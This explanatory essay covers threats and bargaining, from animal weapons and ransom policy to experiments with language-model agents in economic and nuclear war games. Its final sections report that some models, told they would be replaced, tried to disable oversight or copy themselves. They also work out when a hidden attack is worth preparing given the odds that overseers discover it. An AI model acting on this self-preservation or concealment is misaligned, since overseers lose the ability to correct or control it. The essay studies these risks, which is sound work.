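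In *Male Weaponry in a Fighting Cricket*, crickets with larger heads and mouthparts won 55 of 86 contests, or 64 per cent. But weapon size didn't predict the winner of the 38 contests that ended before the males grappled. These crickets seem to benefit from larger weapons mainly when they grapple.

*The hidden links between animal weapons, fighting style, and their effect on contest success* (Palaoro and Cardoso Peixoto, 2022) combined 107 effect sizes from 52 species, each a standardized difference between winners' and losers' weapons. In the paper's computer model, this difference grew as weapons became more important in deciding fights. In the real data, it was larger in species that push or lift their rivals than in species that strike, pierce, pull or squeeze them. Winners and losers also differed more in weapon size than in weapon performance, such as bite force. This could mean that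 animals judge size more easily than strength, but most of the performance data came from crustaceans and reptiles.

### Bluffing with a weak claw

If rivals retreat from large weapons, an animal might benefit from one that only looks dangerous. Male fiddler crabs have one very large claw, which they wave at females and use to fight other males. A male that loses it grows another of similar length. Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000), in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, found that in *Uca annulipes* the new claw is lighter, takes less energy to wave and is less effective in a fight. Up to 44 per cent of males had a regrown claw, which they used to bluff their rivals.

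The bluff works because other males can't tell the two kinds of claw apart, but it is less useful to a male that can't avoid a fight. *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits* (Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell, 2008) reports on fights over burrows in a related species, *Uca mjoebergi*. Owners with original claws defeated 92 of 98 intruders that also had original claws, while owners with regrown claws defeated only 24 of 34. A regrown claw made no clear difference to an intruder's chance of winning. The British Ecological Society's *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals* explains that males tend to challenge others with claws of similar size, so an owner with a long but weak claw may attract an opponent it can't beat.

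Bluffing is easier to sustain when real weapons are dangerous. Suppose a male meets a rival with a large claw. If the claw is weak, the rival flees from a challenge and the challenger gains 40. If it is strong, the challenger loses 72 on average, as in the earlier example. Challenging is worthwhile only if more than 64 per cent of large claws are weak. If an injury meant a loss of 20 instead of 100, that threshold would fall to 17 per cent.

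Some crabs seem to challenge possible bluffers. Asian Scientist's *Fiddler Crabs Call Each Other's Bluff During Fights* describes research by Muramatsu and Koga (2016) in which males with original claws persisted against larger opponents, who would retreat if their own claws had regrown.

Fiddler crabs also have few opportunities to cheat, because a male gets a weak claw only by first losing a strong one. The length of most claws therefore remains a guide to a male's size and strength. In *Uca mjoebergi*, only about 7 per cent of the males studied had regrown claws. Body size accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in the length of original claws, and longer original claws closed with more force even among males of the same body size.

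McCullough and Emlen suggest that other weapons can be honest signals without being a great burden to the animal, if rivals test them often and beat the cheats. Maynard Smith and Price made a similar argument about animals that pretend to be in an uncontrollable rage. If most animals did this, selection would favour those that ignored the display and attacked. A signal that others can't copy would avoid this problem. Maynard Smith and Price's possible example is musth, a periodic state in male elephants during which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

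### How far the comparison with bargaining goes

Like states in an armed peace, animals can settle a dispute by comparing weapons they have already invested in. But the animal that retreats usually gets none of the prize, whereas a weaker state can bargain for a share. If the males in the horn example could divide a territory in proportion to their chances in a fight, the horned male would get 32 of the 40. He gets all 40 because his rival retreats. A modest advantage can therefore be worth more in an animal contest than in a negotiation, which strengthens the incentive to grow larger weapons.

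Animals also can't make enforceable agreements. Two beetles can't promise each other to stay hornless, and their horns finish growing before they meet as adults. Some behaviour does resemble an alliance. *Even Weak Males Help Their Neighbours* (Callander, Jennions and colleagues, 2011) describes male fiddler crabs that help smaller neighbours drive off intruders. They help when the neighbour would probably lose alone and the helper is larger than the intruder. This doesn't require a promise if the helper gains immediately, for example by keeping a weak neighbour instead of getting a stronger one.

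How much an animal invests in a weapon is also a poor measure of how much it invests in contests, because many weapons have other uses. Female fiddler crabs, for example, prefer males with large claws. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* argues that long, light claws are better for waving and short, heavy ones for fighting. Claws may also protect crabs from predators, as *Fiddler crab claws work as a deflection antipredator defence* finds that their colour can draw attacks away from the body.

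If weapons were mainly an investment in winning mates, they should be larger in species where winning a fight gives males more certain access to females or their eggs. *Do reproductive characteristics of the species explain differences in the investment in weapon size present in males?* tested this prediction with a meta-analysis of arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, and found no relationship between these rewards and the size of males' weapons. Differences in how much weapons burden males might hide the effect, since a horn that is little burden can grow large even when the reward is small. But the result is evidence that the value of winning alone doesn't explain weapon size.

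## Does refusing to pay stop others from preparing threats?

Threatening people is worthwhile only if enough of them give in, just as horned beetles do well in contests because hornless rivals retreat. But people can decide in advance not to give in. A *no-concessions policy* is a standing refusal to pay or yield to a class of threats.

The United States adopted a policy of refusing concessions to terrorist kidnappers in March 1973, without much planning. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that the group Black September had seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Answering a question at a press conference, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news and killed both diplomats and a Belgian official hours later. Nixon's answer then became general policy. The policy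 might discourage other groups from building *threat capacity*, the means to make another party worse off if that party refuses a demand.

### When preparing a threat pays

Suppose a gang spends k preparing a threat and then demands D. The victim pays with probability q. If the victim refuses, the gang carries out the threat, which costs the gang x. Preparing the threat pays if

qD − (1 − q)x − k > 0,

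or in other words if q is greater than (k + x)/(D + x). With a demand of 100, a preparation cost of 20 and a cost of 10 for carrying out the threat, q must exceed 30/110, or about 27 per cent. Victims can therefore deter this gang without refusing every time.

Deterring a gang that has prepared is harder because it has already spent the 20. It gains from making the demand whenever victims pay more than 10/110, or 9 per cent, of the time. If victims paid 15 per cent of the time, no new gang would form, but existing ones would keep making demands. The threshold is also low when a gang can reuse its preparations. If it spreads the 20 over ten victims, the cost is 2 each, and the gang makes money if more than 11 per cent of them pay.

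A victim can also raise the threshold by making the threat more expensive to carry out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy $10,000 of his money at a cost of $500 to herself. If her preparations were free, she would gain on average whenever Bob was more than 33 per cent likely to pay. If Bob were certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of her money, she would gain only if he were more than 71 per cent likely to pay. But Bob would then have built the capacity to threaten others, and his neighbours may not be able to tell whether he wants it only for defence.

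### Why victims pay anyway

Reinhard Selten modelled kidnapping as a game in the 1970s, and *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends it. A kidnapper demands a ransom D, and the hostage's family offers C, which can be anything up to D. A rational kidnapper would accept even a tiny offer, because killing the hostage would bring no money and possibly a harsher punishment. Selten therefore assumed that a low offer might provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage irrationally, with probability a(1 − C/D). This probability is a if the family offers nothing, and it falls to zero as the offer rises to D.

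Let W be what the hostage's life is worth to the family and c the chance that the police catch the kidnapper and return the ransom. The highest demand the family will meet in full is then

D = aW/((1 + a)(1 − c)).

If a is 0.25, W is 1,000 and c is 0.2, the kidnapper can demand 250. Better policing raises this amount because the family is more likely to get its money back. If c rose to 0.5, the family would pay 400. The kidnapper would still keep 200 on average but would go to prison more often, so better policing makes kidnapping less attractive.

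If a law made it impossible for the family to pay, a kidnapper who knew this would have no reason to take the hostage. A kidnapper who didn't know this, or didn't believe it, might still take the hostage, and would then kill the hostage a quarter of the time.

The family would therefore like kidnappers to expect a refusal, but once they have taken someone, it wants to pay. Suppose the hostage's release is worth 300 to the family and the ransom is 100. Paying leaves the family 200 better off than refusing. A government that also cares about future hostages has more reason to refuse, but refusing is better only if paying now would lead to more than two extra ransoms of 100 later. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, analyse when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. Such a commitment could help a government that would otherwise be tempted to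 pay in each new case.

The policy deters kidnappers only if they believe it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. As the arms arrived, the kidnappers released some hostages and seized others. Jenkins adds that terrorists sometimes suspect a secret deal even when hostages escape or soldiers rescue them.

Kidnappers also need to know who refuses to pay before they choose a victim. Suppose a gang threatens a hundred firms and can't tell which of them would refuse. A firm that switches from paying to refusing lowers the share of firms that pay by only one percentage point, but bears all the consequences of its refusal. All the firms might gain if they all refused, yet each would rather leave refusing to the others. If the gang can tell which firms refuse, refusing protects those firms, and the gang threatens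 the rest instead.

Argentina's government took a hard line on kidnappings in the early 1970s, and guerrillas began seizing company executives instead. The companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins notes that guerrillas in Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, an amount the Argentine groups could get from a single kidnapping.

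### What the kidnapping data show

Researchers disagree about whether refusing ransoms protects a country's citizens. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, find that concessions led to many more kidnappings. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the American think tank New America, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, also finds little evidence that the American policy of refusing ransoms deters kidnappers.

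| | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | Terrorist kidnappings, 1978–2013 | Kidnapping rates over time in three groups of countries | Successful demands encouraged 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013 |
| New America | 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates, 2001–2016 | Hostages of different nationalities | No clear link between ransom policy and who is taken |
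| Jenkins | 356 kidnappings of Americans, 1970–2016, and case studies | Periods and countries with different policies | Little evidence of deterrence |

Brandt and colleagues use a statistical model to look for dates when the rate of kidnappings changed. They study three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in about 10 per cent of cases with American or British hostages and 24 per cent of cases with hostages from the ten paying countries. For the longer period from 1978 to 2013, they estimate a smaller effect, with concessions leading to between 26 and 57 per cent more kidnappings.

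Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some problems, since the number of citizens it has abroad usually changes slowly. But the strength and location of terrorist groups can change quickly. Jenkins points out that after 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. A growing group might kidnap more people and also collect more ransoms, even if the ransoms didn't cause the kidnappings.

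New America counts 225 American hostages, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. These totals don't measure each person's risk. If more than 1.6 times as many Americans as French people were working in dangerous places, an American there was less likely to be kidnapped than a French person. The database also relies on public sources, so it may miss kidnappings that ended quickly with a secret payment. Such gaps would make citizens of paying countries seem less likely to be kidnapped than they were.

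The findings would be easier to reconcile if ransoms encourage kidnapping in general. A 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center concluded that kidnappers often seize whoever happens to be there and don't seem to choose victims by nationality. A French ransom could then put Americans at greater risk too, and a comparison of the two nationalities would show no effect. But America's refusal would then protect everyone slightly and not Americans in particular, contrary to what Brandt and colleagues concluded.

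The evidence is clearer about what happens to hostages after they are captured. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, compared with 33 per cent of British hostages and 25 per cent of Americans. Hostility to the United States explains some of this gap, and the British and American military campaigns against these groups may also contribute. But Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria and none of the four Americans, so ransoms very likely had some influence.

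Catching kidnappers seems to reduce kidnapping more reliably than refusing to pay them. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins found that kidnappings declined in both Brazil, which made concessions, and Uruguay, which didn't, after their governments crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

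### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many ransomware gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying in 2021, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it planned to ban payments by public bodies, such as hospitals and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. Other British organisations would have to notify the government before paying.

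A legal ban addresses the temptation to pay, because a manager who gave in would be breaking the law. Making the policy visible to gangs is harder. Many gangs search the internet for any badly protected computer and find out whose it is only after breaking in, so they respond to the average victim's chance of paying, which a ban on a few organisations would barely change. This also makes the state bans difficult to evaluate, since attacks on public bodies in North Carolina depend largely on what gangs expect from victims elsewhere. Exempting emergencies would protect hospital patients, but gangs would also learn which victims could still pay.

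Ransomware victims now pay less often, even without broad bans on payment. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the share of its clients' cases ending in payment fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 25 per cent in late 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Yet gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any previous year.

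The threshold formula helps explain why attacks continued. Suppose a gang demands 100 and reuses its software so widely that each attack costs only 2. Publishing stolen files costs almost nothing, so the gang makes money if more than 2 per cent of victims pay. If the share who pay falls from 85 to 25 per cent, the gang's income drops sharply, but each attack is still profitable on average. The gang may even attack more victims to make up for the lost income.

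### Giving in just rarely enough

If victims can deter a gang without always refusing, they might save some hostages by paying occasionally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, has proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining in general, in which a party accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and one considers an even split fair. If the other demands 60, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The party demanding 60 then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have done better by offering an even split. If the two honestly disagree about what is fair, they still reach a deal most of the time, whereas they never would if each rejected every offer it considered unfair.

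For a threat, the fair payment is nothing, so the victim should keep the probability of paying below the threshold. With a preparation cost of 20 and a cost of 10 for carrying out the threat, the threshold depends on the demand as follows:

| Demand | Highest chance of payment that gives no profit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 400 | 7% |

If the victim pays a demand of 100 a quarter of the time, a gang that prepares the threat loses 2.5 on average. If a gang mistakenly makes the threat anyway, and refusing would cost the victim 300, the victim loses 250 on average instead of 300. The rule costs the victim less than total refusal when deterrence fails, but it requires a good estimate of the gang's costs. If preparation actually cost 5, the threshold would be only 14 per cent, and paying a quarter of the time would give the gang an average profit of 12.5.

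The rule is also harder to verify than total refusal. One payment proves that a victim doesn't always refuse, but a victim who truthfully claims to pay a quarter of the time still has a 26 per cent chance of paying at least twice in four cases. A gang would need to see many cases to tell this victim from one who usually gives in. Victims are also likely to keep their payments secret, so the gang may go by what it has heard about other victims.

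Some attackers benefit from the harm itself, which makes x negative. Suppose a group values the publicity from killing a hostage at 40 and spends 20 on preparation. It gains 20 even if nobody ever pays, so no policy on ransoms will deter it. Jenkins thinks the most important reason American policy might fail is that terrorists are indifferent to it. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or concessions from a different government. Paying such a group less often would still reduce its income, but more hostages would be killed.

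An attacker may also have committed to the threat before learning the victim's policy. Refusing is then too late to prevent this threat and can only discourage later ones. *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows that better information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If each side could predict the other perfectly, the attacker might foresee a refusal and make no threat, or the victim might foresee an unbreakable commitment and pay. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit without knowing the other has, the attacker carries out the threat.

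### Threats, penalties and refusals to trade

A party that refuses to reward threats also has to decide what counts as one. Suppose the distributor tells the cheese-maker that it will fill its lorries with other goods unless it gets better terms. If the cheese-maker treats this as a threat and refuses to negotiate, the two may lose a surplus of 40. The distributor's warning that it would flood the weekend markets with cheap cheese is different, because flooding the markets would leave the cheese-maker worse off than simply having no deal.

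*Factors of extortion scenarios* compares each action with a "default option", which might be what a party would do if it considered only its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than this default. Extortion is a threat to leave the other party worse off than the default unless it pays. Retaliation also harms the other party, but only in response to that party's harmful or uncooperative actions.

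The default is often hard to identify. Striking workers lose their wages and hurt their employer, so a strike looks like extortion if the default is to keep working. If the default is that nobody has to work without an agreed wage, the strike is a refusal to trade. One could instead ask whether the target would end up worse off than if the parties had never met. By that test, flooding the market is a threat, but a strike usually isn't. In cases of hold-up, however, the test can treat a mere refusal to trade as a threat. A buyer who refuses to pay a fair price for a specialised product may leave the seller worse off than if they had never met.

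Legal penalties fail the same test, since a fine leaves an offender worse off than if the court didn't exist. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests judging the practice as a whole, by asking whether the average party would be better off if it existed. Most people benefit from courts that punish theft, and even from laws that punish people who won't help in an emergency. Kidnapping for ransom harms almost everyone except kidnappers. This approach gives sensible answers in clear cases, but lawsuits are harder to judge because the threat of a trial can support both valid and worthless claims.

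Disagreement over these labels can cause conflict. Suppose one state imposes sanctions on another for breaking an agreement, but the other denies breaking it and sees the sanctions as extortion. If both follow a policy of never yielding to threats, the second state won't comply and may retaliate, and the first will treat the retaliation as a new threat. Carrying out these threats would harm both states, even though each was following a policy meant to make threats unprofitable.

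## What do language-model agents do in games of investment and arming?

Firms may soon use language models, which are programs that generate text, to buy, sell and negotiate for them. To find out how such agents would behave, researchers give a model a role and the written rules of a game, then prompt it to choose a move. They can easily repeat these experiments and can also prompt the model for a reason for each choice.

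### Investing before the price is set

In October 2026 Yao and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the hold-up game that Hoppe and Schmitz had played with people. Each agent was instructed to maximise the profit of the company it represented, such as an aquarium or the firm selling it a water treatment unit. As in the original game, adapting the unit being sold cost the seller 8 and raised its value from 10 to 22, but the amounts were now in thousands of dollars, and half of the scenarios tripled them. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to a copy of itself.

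Yao and colleagues kept the four original contracts and added a version without a contract. The prompt for that version mentioned 15 as a common but non-binding price.

| Contract | Seller invested | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 288 games | Sale for 0 or 1 |
| None, but 15 mentioned as a common price | 0 of 288 | Sale for 0 or 1 |
| Fixed price of 15 | 0 of 288 | Buyer refused to sign |
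| Option to buy at 15 | 288 of 288 | Sale at 15 |
| Renegotiable option | 0 of 288 | Sale for 0 or 1 |

The agents differed most from people under the renegotiable option. Two thirds of human sellers had trusted that option enough to invest. The agents did not use a signed contract or a mention of the price as a reference point. One Opus seller reasoned that the buyer would let the option lapse and offer about 0 whatever the seller did, and concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

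The sellers judged the buyers correctly. No seller invested without a contract or with a renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues asked separate buyer agents what they would offer a seller that had already invested in those conditions. None offered more than 1, even for a unit worth 22 or, with the tripled amounts, 66. The experiment didn't include the seller's reply, so it doesn't show whether an agent that had already spent 8 would refuse an insulting price, as some people do.

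### Calculation or a remembered answer?

Hold-up is a standard topic in economics, so the models may have learned from their training data that an ordinary option protects investment and a renegotiable one doesn't. The instruction to maximise profit could also have produced the result by itself. Yao and colleagues ran further experiments to test both explanations.

The researchers first removed the profit instruction from 576 games. Every seller still invested under the ordinary option, and none did without a contract or under the renegotiable option. But the rules still listed each side's payoffs, and one of the two wordings called them profit. The agents had no other goal to pursue, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would behave if they also cared about fairness or a long relationship.

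Changing the numbers was a better test of whether the sellers were repeating a textbook answer. In one game, adapting the unit cost 8 and raised its value from 14 to 42, and the option price was 10. The buyer would pay 10 even for the unadapted unit, so the seller would only lose money by investing. A seller that had learned to invest whenever the option price exceeds the cost would have invested, but none of the 48 sellers in games of this kind did. When a higher option price made investment worthwhile again, all 96 sellers invested.

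In other games, the contract price was so low that investing would secure a sale but lose money, for example by spending 30 to sell at 21. Sol sellers never signed these contracts, which could not earn them anything. Only nine of these games reached the investment decision, all with Opus as the seller, and Opus never invested. The evidence that sellers compared the price with both the cost and the unadapted value is therefore weaker for Sol than for Opus.

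Yao and colleagues also let the investor set the price, which in theory eliminates hold-up. This time the buyer invested, and the seller was a simple pricing program. In one case, a film studio could choose among four levels of investment:

| Investment | Value of the deal | Studio earns if it sets the price | Studio earns if the program sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 79.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 145 | 129.5 | −14.5 |
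| 30 | 167.5 | 137 | −29.5 |
| 45 | 172.5 | 127 | −44.5 |

The program accepted any price of at least 0.5, and when it set the price itself, it left the buyer only 0.5. The studio should therefore invest 30 when it sets the price and nothing when the program does. Opus and Sol chose the best investment level in all 768 of these decisions.

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also invested almost nothing when the program set the price. But when they set the price themselves, Haiku fell short of the best possible result, which averaged 137, by 32, and Luna by 89. Luna lost most of that by offering the program far more than necessary. Telling the models exactly which prices the program would accept reduced the shortfall to 5 for Haiku and 37 for Luna. So a weaker agent may fail to benefit from bargaining power because it misjudges what the other side would accept.

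These results are unusually consistent, but the 288 games with an ordinary option aren't 288 independent tests, because each of three pairs of agents played the same problem in 96 business settings. The prompt also gave every payoff, offered only a few moves and ruled out future dealings between the companies. A real supplier would have to estimate what an investment is worth, and a buyer that exploited the supplier might lose later business.

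### Who attacks first?

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied a game in which striking first brings an advantage. Copies of the same model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking a rival that did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst by doing nothing while the rival attacked.

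The game lasted at most ten periods, but in the basic version the agents knew only that the number was unknown. In three variations, Chupilkin added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send each other messages. Each model played each version 20 times. Chupilkin's figures imply these rates of war for each model:

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Ten periods announced | Messages allowed |
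|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. With three agents, 59 of 65 did, and all three agents attacked together in about half of the 65.

Some of the increase in war with three agents would occur even if no agent became more aggressive. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini independently attacks with a probability of one half, two copies will avoid war a quarter of the time and three copies an eighth of the time, so the war rate would rise from 75 to 87.5 per cent. Sonnet showed the clearest change in behaviour. It never attacked in games with two agents but went to war in 6 of 20 games with three.

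Announcing the number of periods led every model to go to war in every game. An agent has nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, so by backward induction it should attack in the period before, and so on back to the first. Gemini wrote out this argument step by step. But a quarter of these wars began after the first period, so some agents didn't follow the argument at the start.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. In Chupilkin's design, the number of wars in the first period fell from 51 to 33 with messaging, even though agents could not read each other's messages until the second period. The agents may have expected peace to be easier to maintain once they could talk, or the mention of communication may have made the game seem more cooperative.

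The prompt also ranked the outcomes without specifying whether payoffs added up over time. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, but waiting can be worthwhile if every peaceful period adds to the payoff. GPT-5 often emphasised avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet wrote about continuing benefits. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they interpreted the incomplete prompt. The agents couldn't build weapons, so the experiment is evidence about first strikes and not about arming.

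### Using nuclear weapons and acquiring them

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which earlier language models led fictional countries, and some of the models entered arms races. Later experiments have used newer models and more detailed crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear states in 21 games. One state's profile listed 1,944 warheads and the other's listed 347. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

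GPT-5.2 gained nothing from nuclear superiority when its rivals expected restraint. Against the other models, it lost all four games that had no explicit deadline. In games with a deadline, it was much more willing to escalate and won six of eight. This fits the point that the ability to do harm improves a party's terms only if its threat to use that ability is credible. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival. With so few games, it is hard to tell whether the deadline or the rest of the scenario made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

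After nuclear threats, displays or attacks, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But the rules gave an agent trying to win good reason to escalate and avoid concessions, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Some games also tested whether a shift in power would lead agents to attack early. In every such game, the agents reasoned about acting before their chance disappeared. But a Claude agent playing the rising state noted that the scenario included the warning "this opportunity may not come again". Because the window of opportunity was in their instructions, the agents' reasoning is weaker evidence than if they had discovered the window themselves.

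Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked more directly about acquiring weapons. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and asked each to recommend an action for a real country. In 25 scenarios, a country such as Japan, South Korea or Ukraine had to decide whether to pursue nuclear weapons. Every model advised against it in at least 99 per cent of its answers.

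The models disagreed much more on arms control. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, recommended refusing to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so in 41 per cent. The same model could reject new nuclear programmes almost every time and still often oppose limits on weapons. Some of this opposition arose because the models had only two choices. When Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating under conditions.

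The models also rarely chose the most forceful response to another state's nuclear programme. They chose it at rates ranging from under 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and usually preferred an intermediate response.

The models were giving advice. They had no share of a prize to gain from weapons and no rival that might arm at the same time, so their answers don't show that they would refuse to arm in a negotiation. They also chose between "non-proliferation" and "proliferation", terms that carry strong approval and disapproval. A model could give the familiar policy answer without considering whether weapons would improve a country's bargaining position.

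### How much comes from the prompt?

GPT-5.2 took part in both nuclear studies, and its behaviour differed greatly with the setting. In Payne's simulation, it used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 64 per cent of its games. In the benchmark, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about a crisis. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a game gives the model many turns in which it could use nuclear weapons. The simulation also put the model in competition with an opponent and rewarded escalation, whereas the benchmark asked for one piece of advice.

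The models' recommendations also depend on the role they are assigned. In otherwise identical scenarios, the benchmark's models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. This could reflect bias or what the models had learned about the two countries' actual policies. Their answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

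In Payne's simulation, the profile of the second state's leader described him as unpredictable and dramatic. Gemini then described its unpredictability as a strategic tool, partly in the profile's words. Payne points out that every model played both leaders and that models given the same profile behaved differently. This shows that the profile wasn't the only influence, but not how the models would have acted without one.

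A role can also affect whether agents reach a deal. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3, a small Google model, bargain over shares of a road. One represented self-driving vehicles and the other human drivers. Pairs generally agreed more often when at least one agent was told to be fair than when both were told to be aggressive. If they failed to agree within five rounds, a rule divided the road according to traffic. The delay left them with about 66 per cent of the value of an immediate agreement, yet 31 per cent of all negotiations ended this way.

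The results of the hold-up experiment are the hardest of these to attribute to wording or memory, because the agents' choices changed with the payoffs but stayed the same across two wordings. The agents' written reasons are weaker evidence. Chupilkin warns that the agents wrote them under the experiment's instructions and that they don't necessarily reveal how the model reached its choice.

### A test of spending on leverage

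The hold-up experiment shows that capable agents may avoid useful investments that a partner could exploit. An agent that can foresee that risk could probably also see when a better fallback would be worth buying. But the sellers in that experiment couldn't buy one, and the agents in Zhou and colleagues' negotiations couldn't change the rule that applied if they reached no agreement.

A more direct experiment could use the cheese-maker and the distributor, who can earn 100 together and have alternatives worth 20 and 40. Before they bargain, the cheese-maker could pay 4.5 either to raise its own alternative by 10 or to lower the distributor's by 10. A program would then divide the 100 under rules both agents know.

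If the program splits the surplus equally and a deal is certain, an agent that wants the most profit should find it worthwhile either to improve its own alternative or to damage the distributor's. If talks fail one time in five, only improving its own should be worthwhile, and if alternatives count only when someone would take them, neither should be. An agent that has only learned that a strong alternative brings bargaining power might buy one in all three cases. If an agent improved its own alternative but refused to damage the distributor's when both were equally profitable, that would suggest some reluctance to do harm. Describing the harmful purchase neutrally in some games and as sabotage in others would show how much that reluctance depends on the wording.

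The agents should then play again without the program, since a better alternative helps in real talks only if the other side concedes more because of it. To study arming, researchers could use the test of Skaperdas's model suggested earlier, in which some pairs of agents always divide a prize equally and others divide it in proportion to their arms.

All of these games would still list gaining leverage as an option, whereas an agent working for a real company would have to think of it. Researchers could give an agent a simulated purchasing job with email, a budget and a difficult supplier, without mentioning alternatives or threats. They could then record whether it looks for a second supplier or collects information that could damage the first, and how often it does either when neither would improve the price.

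## Would advanced AI systems build up the means to threaten?

A more capable AI agent could prepare for a negotiation over months or years, and might find ways to gain leverage that no prompt had listed. It would have reason to build up threat capacity if four things were true:

1. It has goals that extend over time, so it can benefit from capacity it won't use until later.
2. It expects to bargain.
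3. It can acquire the capacity at an acceptable cost.
4. It expects the capacity to get it better terms.

This argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile or conscious, and states buy missiles for the same four reasons. But it fails for any system that lacks one of those reasons, as many systems do.

### Which systems does the argument fit?

An assistant that answers one question and stops has no later negotiation to prepare for, but a firm could give its AI purchasing agent a lasting goal, such as lowering costs over the next five years. An AI might also pick up lasting goals by accident. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an AI that learned to collect apples in a simple game, along with shields that protected it from monsters. It kept collecting shields even in a place with no monsters. An AI trained in tough negotiations might similarly learn to seek leverage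 for its own sake, even where it brought no better terms.

Whether an AI expects to bargain depends on how powerful it is. An AI that people can switch off whenever they like has little to bargain with, while one that could easily overpower them has little reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein call the systems in between "moderately powerful" and expect this range to be wide.

An AI that builds the means to threaten risks being discovered. Suppose an AI expects to get 60 from a deal. It could give up 5 to prepare an attack, and threatening that attack would raise its share to 75. If its overseers find the preparations, they will shut it down and it will get nothing. If the probability of discovery is p, preparing is worthwhile when 75(1 − p) − 5 is more than 60, so p must be below about 13 per cent. An AI with less to lose would accept more risk. If it expected nothing without the threat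 and 15 with it, preparing would be worthwhile up to about a 67 per cent chance of discovery.

The capacity to threaten improves the terms of a bargain only if the other side knows about it, believes the threat and is willing to give in. This is a particular problem for cyberattacks because, unlike a state parading its missiles, an AI that proves it could break into a rival's computers may also show the rival what to repair.

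### Power and leverage

Many researchers expect advanced AI to seek power for a more general reason, which is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Very different systems might therefore all pursue them. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server. Those actions could help a system keep pursuing its goal even if it never negotiates.

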